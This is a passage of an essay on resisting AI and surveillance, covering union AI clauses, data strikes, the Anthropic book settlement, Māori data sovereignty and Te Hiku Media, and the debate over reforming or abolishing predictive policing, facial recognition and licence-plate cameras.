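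Video game performers in the same union struck for nearly a year before suspending the strike in June 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025). They approved a new contract with 95.04% of the vote, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI*. Technology Law's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a law firm's summary, describes stricter rules for consent. A company must get consent in a separate document or a specially signed addition to the contract, with a reasonably specific description of how it will use the replica. For most uses, it can't get a performer's consent for future games when it first hires her. It also has to pay for each line a vocal replica speaks (about ten words count as a line) and report within 90 days of a game's release which characters used replicas.

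Performers can also suspend their consent to new AI material during a strike, as PC Gamer noted in *The videogame voice actors' strike officially ends*. Otherwise, a company with good replicas might get the work done without them, and the strike would fail.

Hollywood's writers' and actors' unions did not strike in 2026. Writers approved a four-year contract on 24 April, and actors approved theirs on 4 June. More than 90% of the actors who voted supported the contract, though only about 19% of eligible members took part (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*).

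The actors gained more on AI than the writers did. Under the terms in the Association of Talent Agents' *Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), producers may not use an actor's replica during a strike if that use requires her consent and she could have refused to work. From July 2027 they also need her consent to dub her into another language with a replica. The contract also covers "Synthetics", AI-generated performers that don't resemble any identifiable actor. Producers stated that they do not intend to give a Synthetic a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. That phrase is open to dispute, but the union can take a producer to arbitration, and the damages may exceed what a human actor would have earned.

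Neither union stopped the studios from selling its members' past work as training data. According to the WGA's summary of the new contract, a company that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must notify the union, which can ask to discuss the deal and any pay for writers. Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) reports that the studios did not agree to the writers' demand for pay for such licences. The actors got a similar clause, but it covers only licences to companies outside the producer's own group, so a studio could give performances to a sister company for training without having to report it under that clause.

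Creators have firmer control under these contracts than under robots.txt, because a union can enforce a contract. Strikes have also brought better pay, including an immediate rise of 15.17% for the game performers. The contracts limit how film, television and game companies use AI, but they don't slow the development of general models. They also do little for freelance illustrators, who have no single employer to strike against.

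### Withholding work

Taylor and colleagues interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States in spring 2024, including fan-fiction writers, a game designer and a potter. Only one made a living mainly from art. Eight never used generative AI and six rarely did. One said she deliberately avoided it because developers had trained the models on other people's work without consent. Another felt guilty about having once used a chatbot to explain a technical concept.

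Some artists also kept their own work from developers. The potter now shared art only in person, partly because nobody could be sure that a company would respect an opt-out. One participant had seen fan-fiction writers begin their stories with a request not to use them for AI training, but she doubted that this would stop anyone.

Artists who withdraw their work can lose their audience, and the audience may lose work that matters to them. The participant who described those notes had come to understand through fan fiction and fan art that she was queer. If writers take such stories down, fewer readers will find them. People hunting for AI-generated pictures on social media have also wrongly accused artists of using AI, and one participant had friends who now film themselves drawing in case they have to prove that the work is theirs.

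The participants did not all want the same thing. Two liked generative AI. One would never let it write her stories but used it to edit pitch letters. Another wished artists would concentrate on workers' rights. One participant worried that even a model trained with consent could produce pictures that demeaned other people. Taylor and colleagues invited artists with both positive and negative views, but mostly critics volunteered. The interviews are good evidence of why some artists refuse, but they can't show how common refusal is or whether developers notice it.

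Nicholas Vincent and several colleagues have studied how much companies would be hurt if people withdrew their data. They use the term "data leverage" for the power people have because companies depend on their data. They write that people can use this power by withholding or deleting data, which is a data strike, by supplying misleading data, as Nightshade's users do, or by giving their data to a competitor. In a 2019 simulation, Vincent and two co-authors removed some users from a collection of film ratings and measured how much worse a program became at recommending films. They concluded that data strikes could be effective. A company loses customers in an ordinary boycott, but a data strike also makes the product worse for the customers who stay.

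In a later simulation by Vincent and Brent Hecht, a small competitor could in some cases reach 80% of a company's best performance if 20% of the company's users gave it their data. A system learns the most from the first batch of data, and later batches largely repeat it. This helps people who want to build up a rival but makes strikes less effective. If 20% of the data is enough for 80% of the performance, four users in five would have to withhold their data to reduce the company's performance by a fifth.

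A data strike against a language model would probably need even more people, because developers already hold copies of older work and other people's text contains much of the same information. Strikers would have a better chance in a narrow field where a few publishers or a small community produce most of the material, as the results for biomedical research suggest. An individual artist who withholds new work keeps nearly complete control over it, as long as nobody else posts it, but makes no money by withholding it and has no noticeable effect on the models.

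### Payment for pirated books

Authors who sued have won money but have not stopped the training of chatbots on books. The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, and another judge approved the settlement in July 2026. Authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes the settlement as the largest known in a US copyright case and reports that the judge rejected arguments that it was too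 small.

The $1.5 billion is for the pirated copies, not for a licence to train. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that bought the same books could train on them and owe the authors nothing more. The authors therefore gained no power to refuse training on their books, and Anthropic did not have to withdraw its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic takes in $1.5 billion in a little over eight days at the annualised revenue of $65 billion that Cloutier and colleagues reported, though it was a much smaller company when it agreed to the sum in 2025.

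Other courts may still give creators more control, because Alsup's ruling does not bind them and copyright owners have brought dozens of similar cases. In one, against the legal research company Ross Intelligence, a district court decided that training on copyrighted material without consent was not fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying. In October 2026 the WGA and other unions filed arguments in support of *The New York Times* in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI. If courts come to agree that training needs permission, copyright owners will be able to refuse it. But in Hollywood the owner is usually the studio, and the 2026 contract lets a studio license a script for training without the writer's consent.

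## Can Indigenous peoples veto AI uses of their collective data?

Opt-outs and copyright suits depend on a person or company with rights in a particular post, picture or book. Nobody owns a language or a family tree in that way, but some Indigenous peoples claim a collective veto over such things, meaning the group's right to forbid a use of its data even if individual members agree to it. Peoples have been able to enforce this veto for archives they keep themselves. When a foreign developer has already copied their data from the web, they have mostly had to rely on requests.

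### Why the claim belongs to a people

Data sovereignty usually means that data are subject to the laws of the country where they are stored. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) explains that under Indigenous data sovereignty, data should be subject to the laws of the people they are about.

A university could survey drinking on a reserve of 600 people, get signed consent from the 200 who take part, and remove their names before publishing. Individual consent would have worked as intended, but the published rate would describe the whole reserve, and an employer or child-welfare agency might think differently of the 400 people who never consented. The Havasupai had a similar collective interest in their blood samples, and Simpson's refusal to print what people at Kahnawake had told her protected others in the community as well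 as the man she interviewed.

First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles for such cases in 1998. First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* (2022) defines the four letters, which would apply to the survey as follows:

- **Ownership.** The community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information, so the 200 participants could not sign it away.
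- **Control.** The community can seek a say at every stage, from the choice of questions to the management of the results.
- **Access.** The community can see data about itself wherever they are, and decides who else may see them.
- **Possession.** The community physically holds the data, for example on its own server.

The Centre calls possession "the mechanism by which ownership can be asserted and protected". It is probably the most important of the four principles for AI, because developers need a copy of the data to train on it.

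OCAP belongs to First Nations, while the CARE principles, which Indigenous representatives and researchers drafted at a workshop in Botswana in 2018, are meant for Indigenous peoples everywhere. University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* explains them for researchers. Collective benefit means that peoples should gain from the data, and authority to control means that others must respect their right to govern that data. Responsibility obliges people who work with the data to show how their work supports the people's self-determination. Ethics means putting Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing first at every stage. CARE is supposed to complement the FAIR principles, which ask scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The two can conflict because a community can no longer control a recording that anyone may find and reuse.

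The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, comes closest to a veto in international law. It repeatedly refers to free, prior and informed consent, meaning consent given without coercion, before a project starts, and with knowledge of what the project involves. The Declaration is stricter about some matters than others. Article 10 forbids any relocation of a people without this consent. Article 19 requires states to consult peoples "in order to obtain" it before making laws that may affect them, which can be read as a duty to try. Article 31 recognises a right to control cultural heritage, including oral traditions, and Article 11 requires states to provide redress for cultural property taken without consent. Both articles cover language archives, so the Declaration supports redress after cultural property is taken more clearly than a power to prevent the taking.

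Courts have been cautious even where the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples has a strict consent clause. In February 2025, in a case the Kebaowek First Nation brought over a nuclear waste site, a judge of Canada's Federal Court held that the consent standard requires a more thorough process but does not give a people a veto. The Declaration is also not a treaty, and its duties fall on states, not AI companies.

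### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media is a broadcaster in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, that belongs collectively to five *iwi*, or tribes. It began as a radio station in 1990 and has recorded Māori speakers ever since. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) recounts how elders and other native speakers met in May 2013 and passed two resolutions that led the station toward digital technology. They confirmed that its purpose was to pass on the Māori spoken in their own region. About 84% of the tribes' members live elsewhere, so in 2014 the station put its recordings online, on a platform it controlled.

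The archive held thousands of hours of speech, and transcribing it by hand was slow. In 2018 Te Hiku won government funding to teach computers Māori. A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with transcripts, and *Kaitiakitanga*, a conference abstract on the project, reports that Te Hiku collected more than 300 hours of these in ten days. Te Hiku attributes its success in gathering data to the trust it had built with Māori communities.

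It used the data to build Kaituhi, a tool that transcribes Māori. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. The word error rate, roughly the share of words the system gets wrong, fell from 27% to 10%.

They also describe how Te Hiku held back a new version that did better on the fault it was meant to fix. Northern speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say *whakarongo* (to listen) as *hakarongo* but spell it the usual way. Earlier versions had handled this, but the new one sometimes spelled words as they sounded, turning *whakamua* (forward) into *haka mua*, which means nothing. The team suspected that the 930 hours of English they had added were the cause, because English normally spells an "h" sound with "h". They added about 90 hours of Māori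 with more regional variety and over 500 hours of artificial recordings that mix the two languages, and released the model once their language specialists were satisfied. Te Hiku answers to the five tribes whose speech the model was getting wrong, whereas a company that looked only at the average error rate might have released it sooner.

Te Hiku Media wrote a licence for its data and tools based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. It calls itself the caretaker, not the owner, of the recordings. Māori custom governs their use, and any benefit must go back to the people they came from. The station values open-source software but decided not to release its data openly, because most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open technology, while other companies have them. Kukutai (2024) notes that the terms for Te Hiku's speech-processing service forbid using it for surveillance,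 for tracking or to build collections of Māori text and speech. Under Te Hiku's licence for the Kaituhi tool, people who upload their own recordings remain the guardians of them.

Te Hiku has turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. "Ultimately, it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori", its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, said in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023). This is a generative refusal, since Te Hiku withheld the recordings from others and built the technology itself. Te Hiku also accepts limits on its own use of recordings. When it gained access to archived broadcasts in 2024, the conditions published by RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, ruled out making money from them and required a review of how well the tools handled dialect.

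### Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser for dozens of languages that anyone can download. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* that they trained it on 680,000 hours of audio and matching transcripts from the internet. They thank "the millions of people who were involved in creating the data". Chandran reported that 1,381 of those hours, or about one in 500, were in Māori.

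Te Hiku's staff responded with a post, *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Its main questions, which Willison (2023) quotes in *8th February 2023*, are where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to make something from the data and release the result to the world. OpenAI did not respond to Chandran's request for comment.

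Whisper's best version transcribed Māori poorly, with a word error rate of 38.5% on the standard Fleurs test, compared with about 4% in English. The count of 1,381 hours of Māori speech may also be unreliable. Radford and colleagues found that most of the 9,000 hours of Welsh speech they had collected for translation was English that their software had mislabelled. The same may have happened with Māori, but nobody outside OpenAI can check because the company released the models without the data.

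In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell (posting as mmitchell) asked for OpenAI's transcription model Whisper to be retrained without Māori. She had worked with Māori on how others may use their data. The reply was that only OpenAI could retrain it, but that users could block Whisper from choosing Māori when it picks a language before transcribing. This blocks only the output, and anyone else with a copy of the model can leave Māori enabled. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku then explained that his group did not want the data, but wanted to know what data OpenAI had used and how OpenAI had obtained it.

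### One recording, two answers

Suppose a man films his grandmother reciting the family's genealogy, including the marriages, the adoptions and a quarrel over land. She is happy for him to share it, and he posts it on YouTube so that his cousins in Sydney can watch. Their tribe's elders think genealogies should stay within the tribe.

If individual consent is enough, he has done nothing wrong, since the speaker and the person filming both agreed. He has also probably agreed to more than he realised. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* notes that people who upload content to Google's services, including YouTube, give Google the right to make derivative works from it, and this may include training AI models. If the people have a collective veto, he could not grant that right, because the genealogy also describes hundreds of relatives, living and dead, whom nobody asked.

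The veto is convincing here because the recording reveals things about other people. It would be much less convincing if the grandmother had spent ten minutes explaining how to bake bread. That recording would be about as useful for training a Māori speech recogniser as the genealogy, but it would reveal no one else's secrets, and a rule that covered both would let the elders decide whether she may speak her own language in public. Te Hiku also warns that communities that restrict access to their knowledge to protect it may end up keeping it from their own people. A workable veto therefore needs a rule about which recordings it covers, and a body that members accept to decide the hard cases.

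Even a perfect rule would bind only the grandson. The elders can ask him to take the video down, and he may well do so, but a developer that copied it last month has no agreement with them.

### What stops a foreign developer?

Te Hiku's licence binds people who accept its terms to get its tools, but not a company that finds Māori speech elsewhere. Federally recognised tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations, but their authority also has limits. Michael Running Wolf, who founded the non-profit Indigenous in AI, told Chandran that it ends at the border, and that companies have no legal duty to pay communities for data or even to let them see what was collected. Copyright covers particular recordings and texts and usually belongs to the speaker, writer or broadcaster, so a people can enforce it only where it holds the rights. The EU's opt-out for text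 and data mining is likewise available only to rights holders.

No court appears to have decided whether a developer may train on a people's data against its wishes. Governments and the UN have not settled the question in 2025 or 2026 either, although Indigenous organisations have continued to write their own rules, such as the data strategy that Canada's Métis National Council issued in 2025. In *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, a September 2026 opinion piece for the UN's magazine, Park (2026) called for a framework that would put Indigenous peoples at the centre of the AI ecosystem. States would still need to pass laws before such a framework could stop a company from using a people's data.

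Indigenous peoples can also make demands and hope that a developer cares about its reputation. *IKTRACE* (2026) reports that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which forbids unauthorised data mining, demanded that AI repositories delete data someone had improperly taken from it. Such a demand is more promising for a dataset than for a trained model like Whisper, since a repository can delete a file.

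Some groups are therefore focusing on holding their data themselves. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), the Māori technologist Amber Craig says that people at Papawai Marae, a Māori community centre in the Wairarapa region, are thinking about how to bring back data that others have collected about their land and water and host it on their own land. Local hosting would protect whatever they record from now on, but it can't get back the copies that others keep.

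### Who speaks for a people?

When Te Hiku accused the translation company Lionbridge of digital colonisation, the Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru objected in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?* that Te Hiku had a conflict of interest, because it was competing with Lionbridge to digitise the language. He also argued that the language does not belong to "one person, one Iwi or Māori", since it is an official language of New Zealand, the government spends heavily to promote it, and campaigners fought for everyone to use it. He pointed out that Māori businesses had commercialised it too, for example with an online dictionary that charges its users.

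Te Hiku can reply that it claims guardianship of recordings, not of the language, and that its mandate comes from the elders of the tribes that own Te Hiku. This is a good defence of its decision to keep its own archive from Lionbridge, but it would not entitle Te Hiku to speak for people elsewhere in New Zealand who want Lionbridge's help. The conflict of interest does little to decide the question, since whoever looks after an archive is likely to be building something with it. Taiuru objects to one group's claim and does not defend foreign developers. In 2023 he told Chandran that Indigenous peoples without sovereignty over their data "will simply be re-colonised in this information society".

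The disagreement also shows that a collective veto is easier to apply to one archive than to a whole language. A single guardian can withhold an archive, but keeping the Māori language out of AI would require every tribe, broadcaster, school and family with recordings to refuse, because a developer needs only a few of them to agree. Anyone who asks OpenAI to remove the language from Whisper is also asking on behalf of every speaker, including those who would like Whisper to understand them, so Mitchell was right to propose talking to Māori people first.

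### Does a language lose by staying out?

Critics accuse refusers of abandoning people who would benefit, and this worry extends to speakers of Indigenous languages, many of which are close to disappearing. If phones and computers understand only English, children who use them all day will speak English to them. More training data helps. Radford and colleagues found that a language's error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in its training data, and they suggested that a special effort to collect data for rarer languages would bring large gains. Jones himself thinks generative AI can help revive Indigenous languages.

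*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that slogans such as "no language left behind", the title of a paper on Meta's translation models, can serve to justify taking data from the communities concerned. AI models can also handle a language badly even when they include it. According to *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawaiʻi, AI models mistranslate traditional Hawaiian stories and leave out a letter of the alphabet. Learners of a language with few fluent speakers may not notice such mistakes and could pass them on.

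Te Hiku's tools are better evidence that a people can refuse outsiders and still have the technology. But Te Hiku had three decades of recordings, public funding and a staff of engineers. A community with 50 elderly speakers and a box of cassettes may have to choose between working with an outside company and having no tools, and it has less time to decide. Running Wolf suggests an Indigenous data cooperative, which could pay communities for their data and speed up research. It might also give small communities some of the bargaining power Te Hiku has.

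Meanwhile, outside companies have kept improving their Māori transcription. ElevenLabs' *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription* advertises a word error rate of 3.1% on Fleurs, the test on which Whisper scored 38.5%. Te Hiku has kept control of its elders' recordings, but its refusal has not stopped foreign companies from building transcription tools that Māori speakers can use.

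## Should harmful surveillance technology be reformed or abolished?

Te Hiku turned foreign companies away because it wanted speech technology on Māori terms. Many people whom police monitor with surveillance software reject it entirely. Reformers reply that audits, better data and stricter rules could make it fair. The two sides have argued longest about predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it.

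### Forecasting places and people

Place-based software picks places for officers to patrol. The best-known product, PredPol, selected plots of 500 by 500 feet, and BuzzFeed News reported the company's claim that officers could prevent crimes by going to them. PredPol's formula borrows from the study of earthquakes. It gives each area a background rate of crime, and each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast there, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely.

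Person-based software scores individuals. Under Operation LASER, which ran from 2011 to 2019, the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) used a data platform from Palantir to give people risk scores, then targeted the highest scorers. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a volunteer group from the Skid Row neighbourhood, campaigned to end the programme. Its *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform* reports that one fifth of the people whom police labelled "chronic offenders" had no previous arrest or police contact. Nearly half of those targeted were Black, although fewer than a tenth of the city's residents are. This kind of scoring is a form of predictive optimisation, which Wang, Kapoor and colleagues consider illegitimate by default.

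### How patrols produce the records that send more patrols

Crime forecasts depend on records of past crime, and some of those records exist only because an officer was there. A shopkeeper will report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby, but people seldom call the police about a stranger carrying drugs. Officers find drug possession by stopping people, so they record it in the places they patrol.

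Suppose a police force has one patrol and two districts, North and South, and a night's patrol in either district has a one in ten chance of finding a crime. The old records happen to show 12 crimes in North and eight in South. If the force divides the next 100 nights in proportion to those records, the patrol spends 60 nights in North and finds about six crimes, and 40 in South and finds about four. If the force instead sends the patrol every night to the district with more recorded crimes, it finds about ten, all in North.

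| Nights passed | Records if patrols follow the proportions (North, South) | Records if every patrol goes to the top district (North, South) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 8 | 12, 8 |
| 100 | 18, 12 | 22, 8 |
| 200 | 24, 16 | 32, 8 |

If patrols follow each district's share of recorded crime, North's recorded share stays at 60%, when its true share is half. If every patrol goes to the district with the most recorded crime, North's recorded share rises to 80%, although neither district has changed.

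*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved that sending patrols in proportion to recorded crime can still concentrate them all in one district. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second, though the right split is about 48 to 52. The shift can be slow when the rates are this close. With one patrol a night and ten records for each district at the start, the second district would be getting only about 60% of patrols after 42 years. The shift is faster when the rates differ more. In a simulation that used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, the district with the higher rate should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up with all of them.

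Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it, so it should be worse for drug crime than for burglary, which residents report more often. Ensign and colleagues also found a way to correct it. If police go to one district 90% of the time, the software should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and only 10% of those they discover in the other. When they filtered PredPol's data this way, its simulated forecasts varied around the correct split between the districts, though they remained noisy. The correction assumes that the remaining records reflect actual crime, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that they don't.

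### Repairing the technology or dismantling it

Reformers see the loop as a fault that somebody can find and fix. They want corrections like the one above and independent audits of whom the software targets and how often it is wrong. They want police to publish what technology they have and how they use it. Some would also require officers to get a warrant before searching stored data about a person.

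Abolitionists want to dismantle the technology, and many also want to dismantle policing and spend the money on housing, health care and other things they expect to keep people safe. *Retooling Solidarity, Reimagining Justice*, a chapter of Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019), gives one reason to distrust repairs, which is that designers who set out to fix racial bias have sometimes done the opposite. Benjamin includes these failed fixes in what she calls the "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that segregated the American South. The term describes technology whose design brings racist habits back into society while the people who made the algorithms stay out of sight. Some of her other examples openly amplify hierarchies, and many more copy them by ignoring them.

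Barabas (2022), in *Refusal in Data Ethics*, describes how she came to a similar view. In 2016 her team wanted to build a platform for auditing pre-trial risk tools, which courts use to help decide whom to release before trial. The community organisers invited to help design it declined, saying that inaccurate scores were not the main problem and that the same court data could be used to study how judges decide. The team dropped the platform and built a tool that estimates the risk that a judge will unlawfully detain someone. Barabas also warns researchers against trying to prove harm with the authorities' own data, which cover little besides arrests and convictions. Her team turned down a study of electronic ankle tags partly because court records left out most of the tags' effects on people.

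In June 2020, researchers publicly opposed a paper on similar grounds. Harrisburg University had announced that the paper described software that could supposedly identify criminals from a photograph "with 80% accuracy and with no racial bias". The Coalition for Critical Technology, a group of academics and practitioners, wrote a letter asking the publisher, Springer, to withdraw the paper and condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter when VentureBeat reported on it. The signatories mainly argued that the statistics record whom the legal system punishes, and that the system treats people of colour more harshly at every stage. A program could therefore match the records very accurately without identifying who is dangerous. Springer replied that an editor had already decided to reject the paper on 16 June. If so, the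 letter did not cause the rejection. Springer did not take up the wider demand for condemnation.

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition also opposes transparency laws, which many campaigners support. Its *Fuck the Police, Trust the People* (2020) calls them "surveillance bureaucracy". New York's POST Act, for example, requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance tool, accept comments for 45 days and consider them, but not to act on them. The Coalition also objects to laws that require public hearings and a vote, because police can then claim that the community approved. Its best evidence is an email it obtained about a presentation in which a campaigner for such votes told the LAPD that under his model "no surveillance proposal has been permanently rejected".

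### A test from prison abolition

Abolitionists support some partial changes. They distinguish reformist reforms, which make a harmful institution more efficient or legitimate, from non-reformist ones, which weaken it. Barabas quotes the geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore, who describes the second kind as "deliberate change that does not create more obstacles in the larger struggle". Critical Resistance (2022), an American group that campaigns against prisons and policing, uses four questions to tell the two kinds apart. In its view, cutting the size of the police force passes the test, but body cameras fail on all four questions because they cost money, add a surveillance tool, and suggest that policing is safe when officers follow the rules.

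Here are the same questions for three ways of dealing with predictive software.

| Question | Audit | Moratorium | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it reduce police funding? | No, and somebody must pay the auditors | Only if the money leaves the police budget | Only if the money leaves the police budget |
| Does it challenge the idea that police make people safer? | No, and a good result supports the idea | Depends on the reason given | Depends on the reason given |
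| Does it take away tools? | Only if officials act on a bad result | Yes, for a time | Yes |
| Does it reduce the scale of policing? | No | Perhaps, for a time | Perhaps, unless officers patrol the same streets anyway |

The audit fails the test, and even the ban gets only one clear yes. But the end of Operation LASER shows a weakness in the test. Police Magazine (2019) reported that the LAPD's chief, Michel Moore, decided to scrap the programme's list of individuals after criticism from privacy groups and a 52-page audit by the department's inspector general. So an audit, which counts as a reformist reform, helped to end a programme that abolitionists had fought for years. The Coalition credits its own organising. Both probably mattered, since the audit gave officials a reason they could accept and the campaign made the problem harder for them to ignore.

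*Reforming Abolition*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, makes the best general case against the test. "Non-reformist reform" is as hard to define as "abolition", so the test doesn't determine which changes to support. It also rules out changes that would help people who are suffering now, and it gives up chances to organise the people who are worst off. A man whom police stop every week because of a faulty score would benefit from a corrected score next month, whatever happens to policing in 20 years. In California, the Coalition helped to defeat a 2018 bill to set up local approval of surveillance technology. Its defeat took no technology away from the police, so towns without a ban or a local approval law gained nothing obvious.

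Abolitionists can answer that reformed programmes tend to outlast the scandals that led to the reforms, and some evidence from Los Angeles supports this.

### What became of predictive policing

The LAPD stopped using PredPol in April 2020. In his memo, Moore blamed the pandemic budget crisis, not activists' concerns. Hamid Khan of the Coalition told BuzzFeed News that the decision was "the community rising up". Internal audits had found it hard to measure whether the software affected crime. That same month, according to the Coalition, the LAPD announced a new framework, Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and changed its slogan from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing".

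Santa Cruz, the Californian city where PredPol had its headquarters, became the first in the United States to ban predictive policing when its council voted 7–0 on 23 June 2020. KQED reported that the police had dropped the software in 2017, when Andy Mills took over as chief, so the council was preventing its return. Mills supported a ban that would last until scientists had reviewed and proven the technology. He also thought it could have worked if police had used it to solve problems together with residents instead of purely for enforcement, according to Route Fifty's *Santa Cruz bans predictive policing* (2020).

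The *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2020) reflects his condition. The council may lift the ban by resolution if it finds that the technology meets peer-reviewed standards, protects civil rights and "will not perpetuate bias". The ban is in effect a moratorium without an end date. PredPol publicly supported the condition on bias, and presumably thought it could meet it.

Later evidence suggests that the software would have had difficulty meeting the scientific condition. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 of Geolitica's 2018 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported to the police afterward. Fewer than 100 forecasts, under 0.5%, matched a reported crime's type, location and shift. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

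The software issued about 80 forecasts a day in Plainfield, which never recorded more than 22 crimes in one day, so most forecasts were bound to be wrong. Some that were counted as wrong may have been right, because victims report fewer than half of crimes. The low hit rate also doesn't show whether the forecasts were more accurate than locations picked at random or by an experienced sergeant. But Plainfield paid $20,500 for the first year, and its officers hardly used the software. Captain David Guarino said the money could have gone to the department's summer mentoring programme for children, which is close to what an abolitionist would have proposed. When The Markup asked the 37 other police departments it had studied, none could point to an arrest that came directly from a forecast.

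Geolitica closed at the end of 2023 without announcing any moral objection to its work. SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, hired its engineers and took over its customers. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's crime prediction code, but it had already bought HunchLab, a rival forecasting product, in 2018.

Crime data can also be used for purposes other than directing patrols. Researchers in Newark, New Jersey, matched records of aggravated assaults with land use and found that many happened around vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to choose where to build affordable homes, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces. This project and PredPol both begin with crime reports and a map, so someone who judged only the software would miss the difference between them.

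### Bans on facial recognition

The question is harder for facial recognition, which works much better than crime forecasting and keeps improving. The Santa Cruz vote also made the city the eighth to ban facial recognition, after San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and four places in Massachusetts, according to Oakland Privacy's *First Municipal Ban on Predictive Policing in Santa Cruz*. Boston's council voted for a ban a day later. The digital rights group EFF reported that Oakland then added a ban on predictive policing to an earlier law that requires police to get permission for any other surveillance technology. Oakland shows that a city can ban the worst tools and regulate the rest in one law, though the Coalition would reject the regulatory part.

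Some of these bans have been loosened or circumvented. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, but in 2022, during a surge in murders, the city let police use the technology to investigate violent crime. In 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that officers there had also been receiving live facial recognition alerts from a private camera network, which the city's rules did not allow. A year earlier, the newspaper found that police in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, two cities with bans, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

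Several early bans on facial recognition followed findings that the software misidentified darker-skinned people more often, so better accuracy has removed some of the campaigners' arguments. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) offers an argument that doesn't depend on errors. A typical system crops a face out of a scene of about two million pixel values, straightens it to a standard pose, reduces it to 512 numbers, and declares a match if two such lists are close enough. Institutions treat the numbers as the person's identity, and the person has no way to object. Da Hora concludes that people should refuse this kind of identification as a basis for rights and access, however accurate it becomes.

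Reformers can answer part of this objection. Requiring officials to have other evidence before acting on a match, and offering a quick appeal, would give people a way to object. These rules would not help someone who doesn't want to be identified at a protest at all, and a perfectly accurate system would make that harm worse. The case for banning the technology's use on public crowds therefore gets stronger as the technology improves, unlike a case based on bias.

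### Licence-plate cameras in 2026

In 2026 the main local fight in the United States is over automated licence-plate readers, especially Flock's. The cameras photograph each passing vehicle and record its plate, appearance, place and time in a database that police across the country can search. Police call the cameras invaluable for fighting crime, while some critics consider them unconstitutional, warrantless mass surveillance, according to PBS News' *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target* (2026).

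On 3 November, voters in League City, a Houston suburb with 55 Flock cameras, rejected them by 25,436 votes to 21,673 in unofficial results. Percival (2026), in *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras*, reports that the vote was advisory, but that the council had resolved in October to remove or cover the cameras within 72 hours of certifying a "no" vote. York, Maine, also voted on its cameras. Lipton (2026), writing for EFF in *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box*, calls the results overwhelming, though League City's majority was 54%.

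League City residents voted on whether police should continue using the cameras, so a voter could believe that the cameras help solve crimes and still vote no. A reformer might say that a warrant rule and short storage periods would have addressed most of the concerns. Several Texas police departments have arrested officers or opened investigations over alleged misuse of Flock data, and an officer who needs a judge's approval can't easily look up a former girlfriend's car. But the cameras would still record everybody under a warrant rule, and a later council could drop the rule without installing anything new.

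League City's refusal is also narrower than it looks. The question covered only the police department's own readers at fixed locations on public roads, not readers on patrol cars, privately installed cameras, or officers' access to what other towns record. Cameras that have been covered can also easily be uncovered.

### Can AI serve abolitionist aims?

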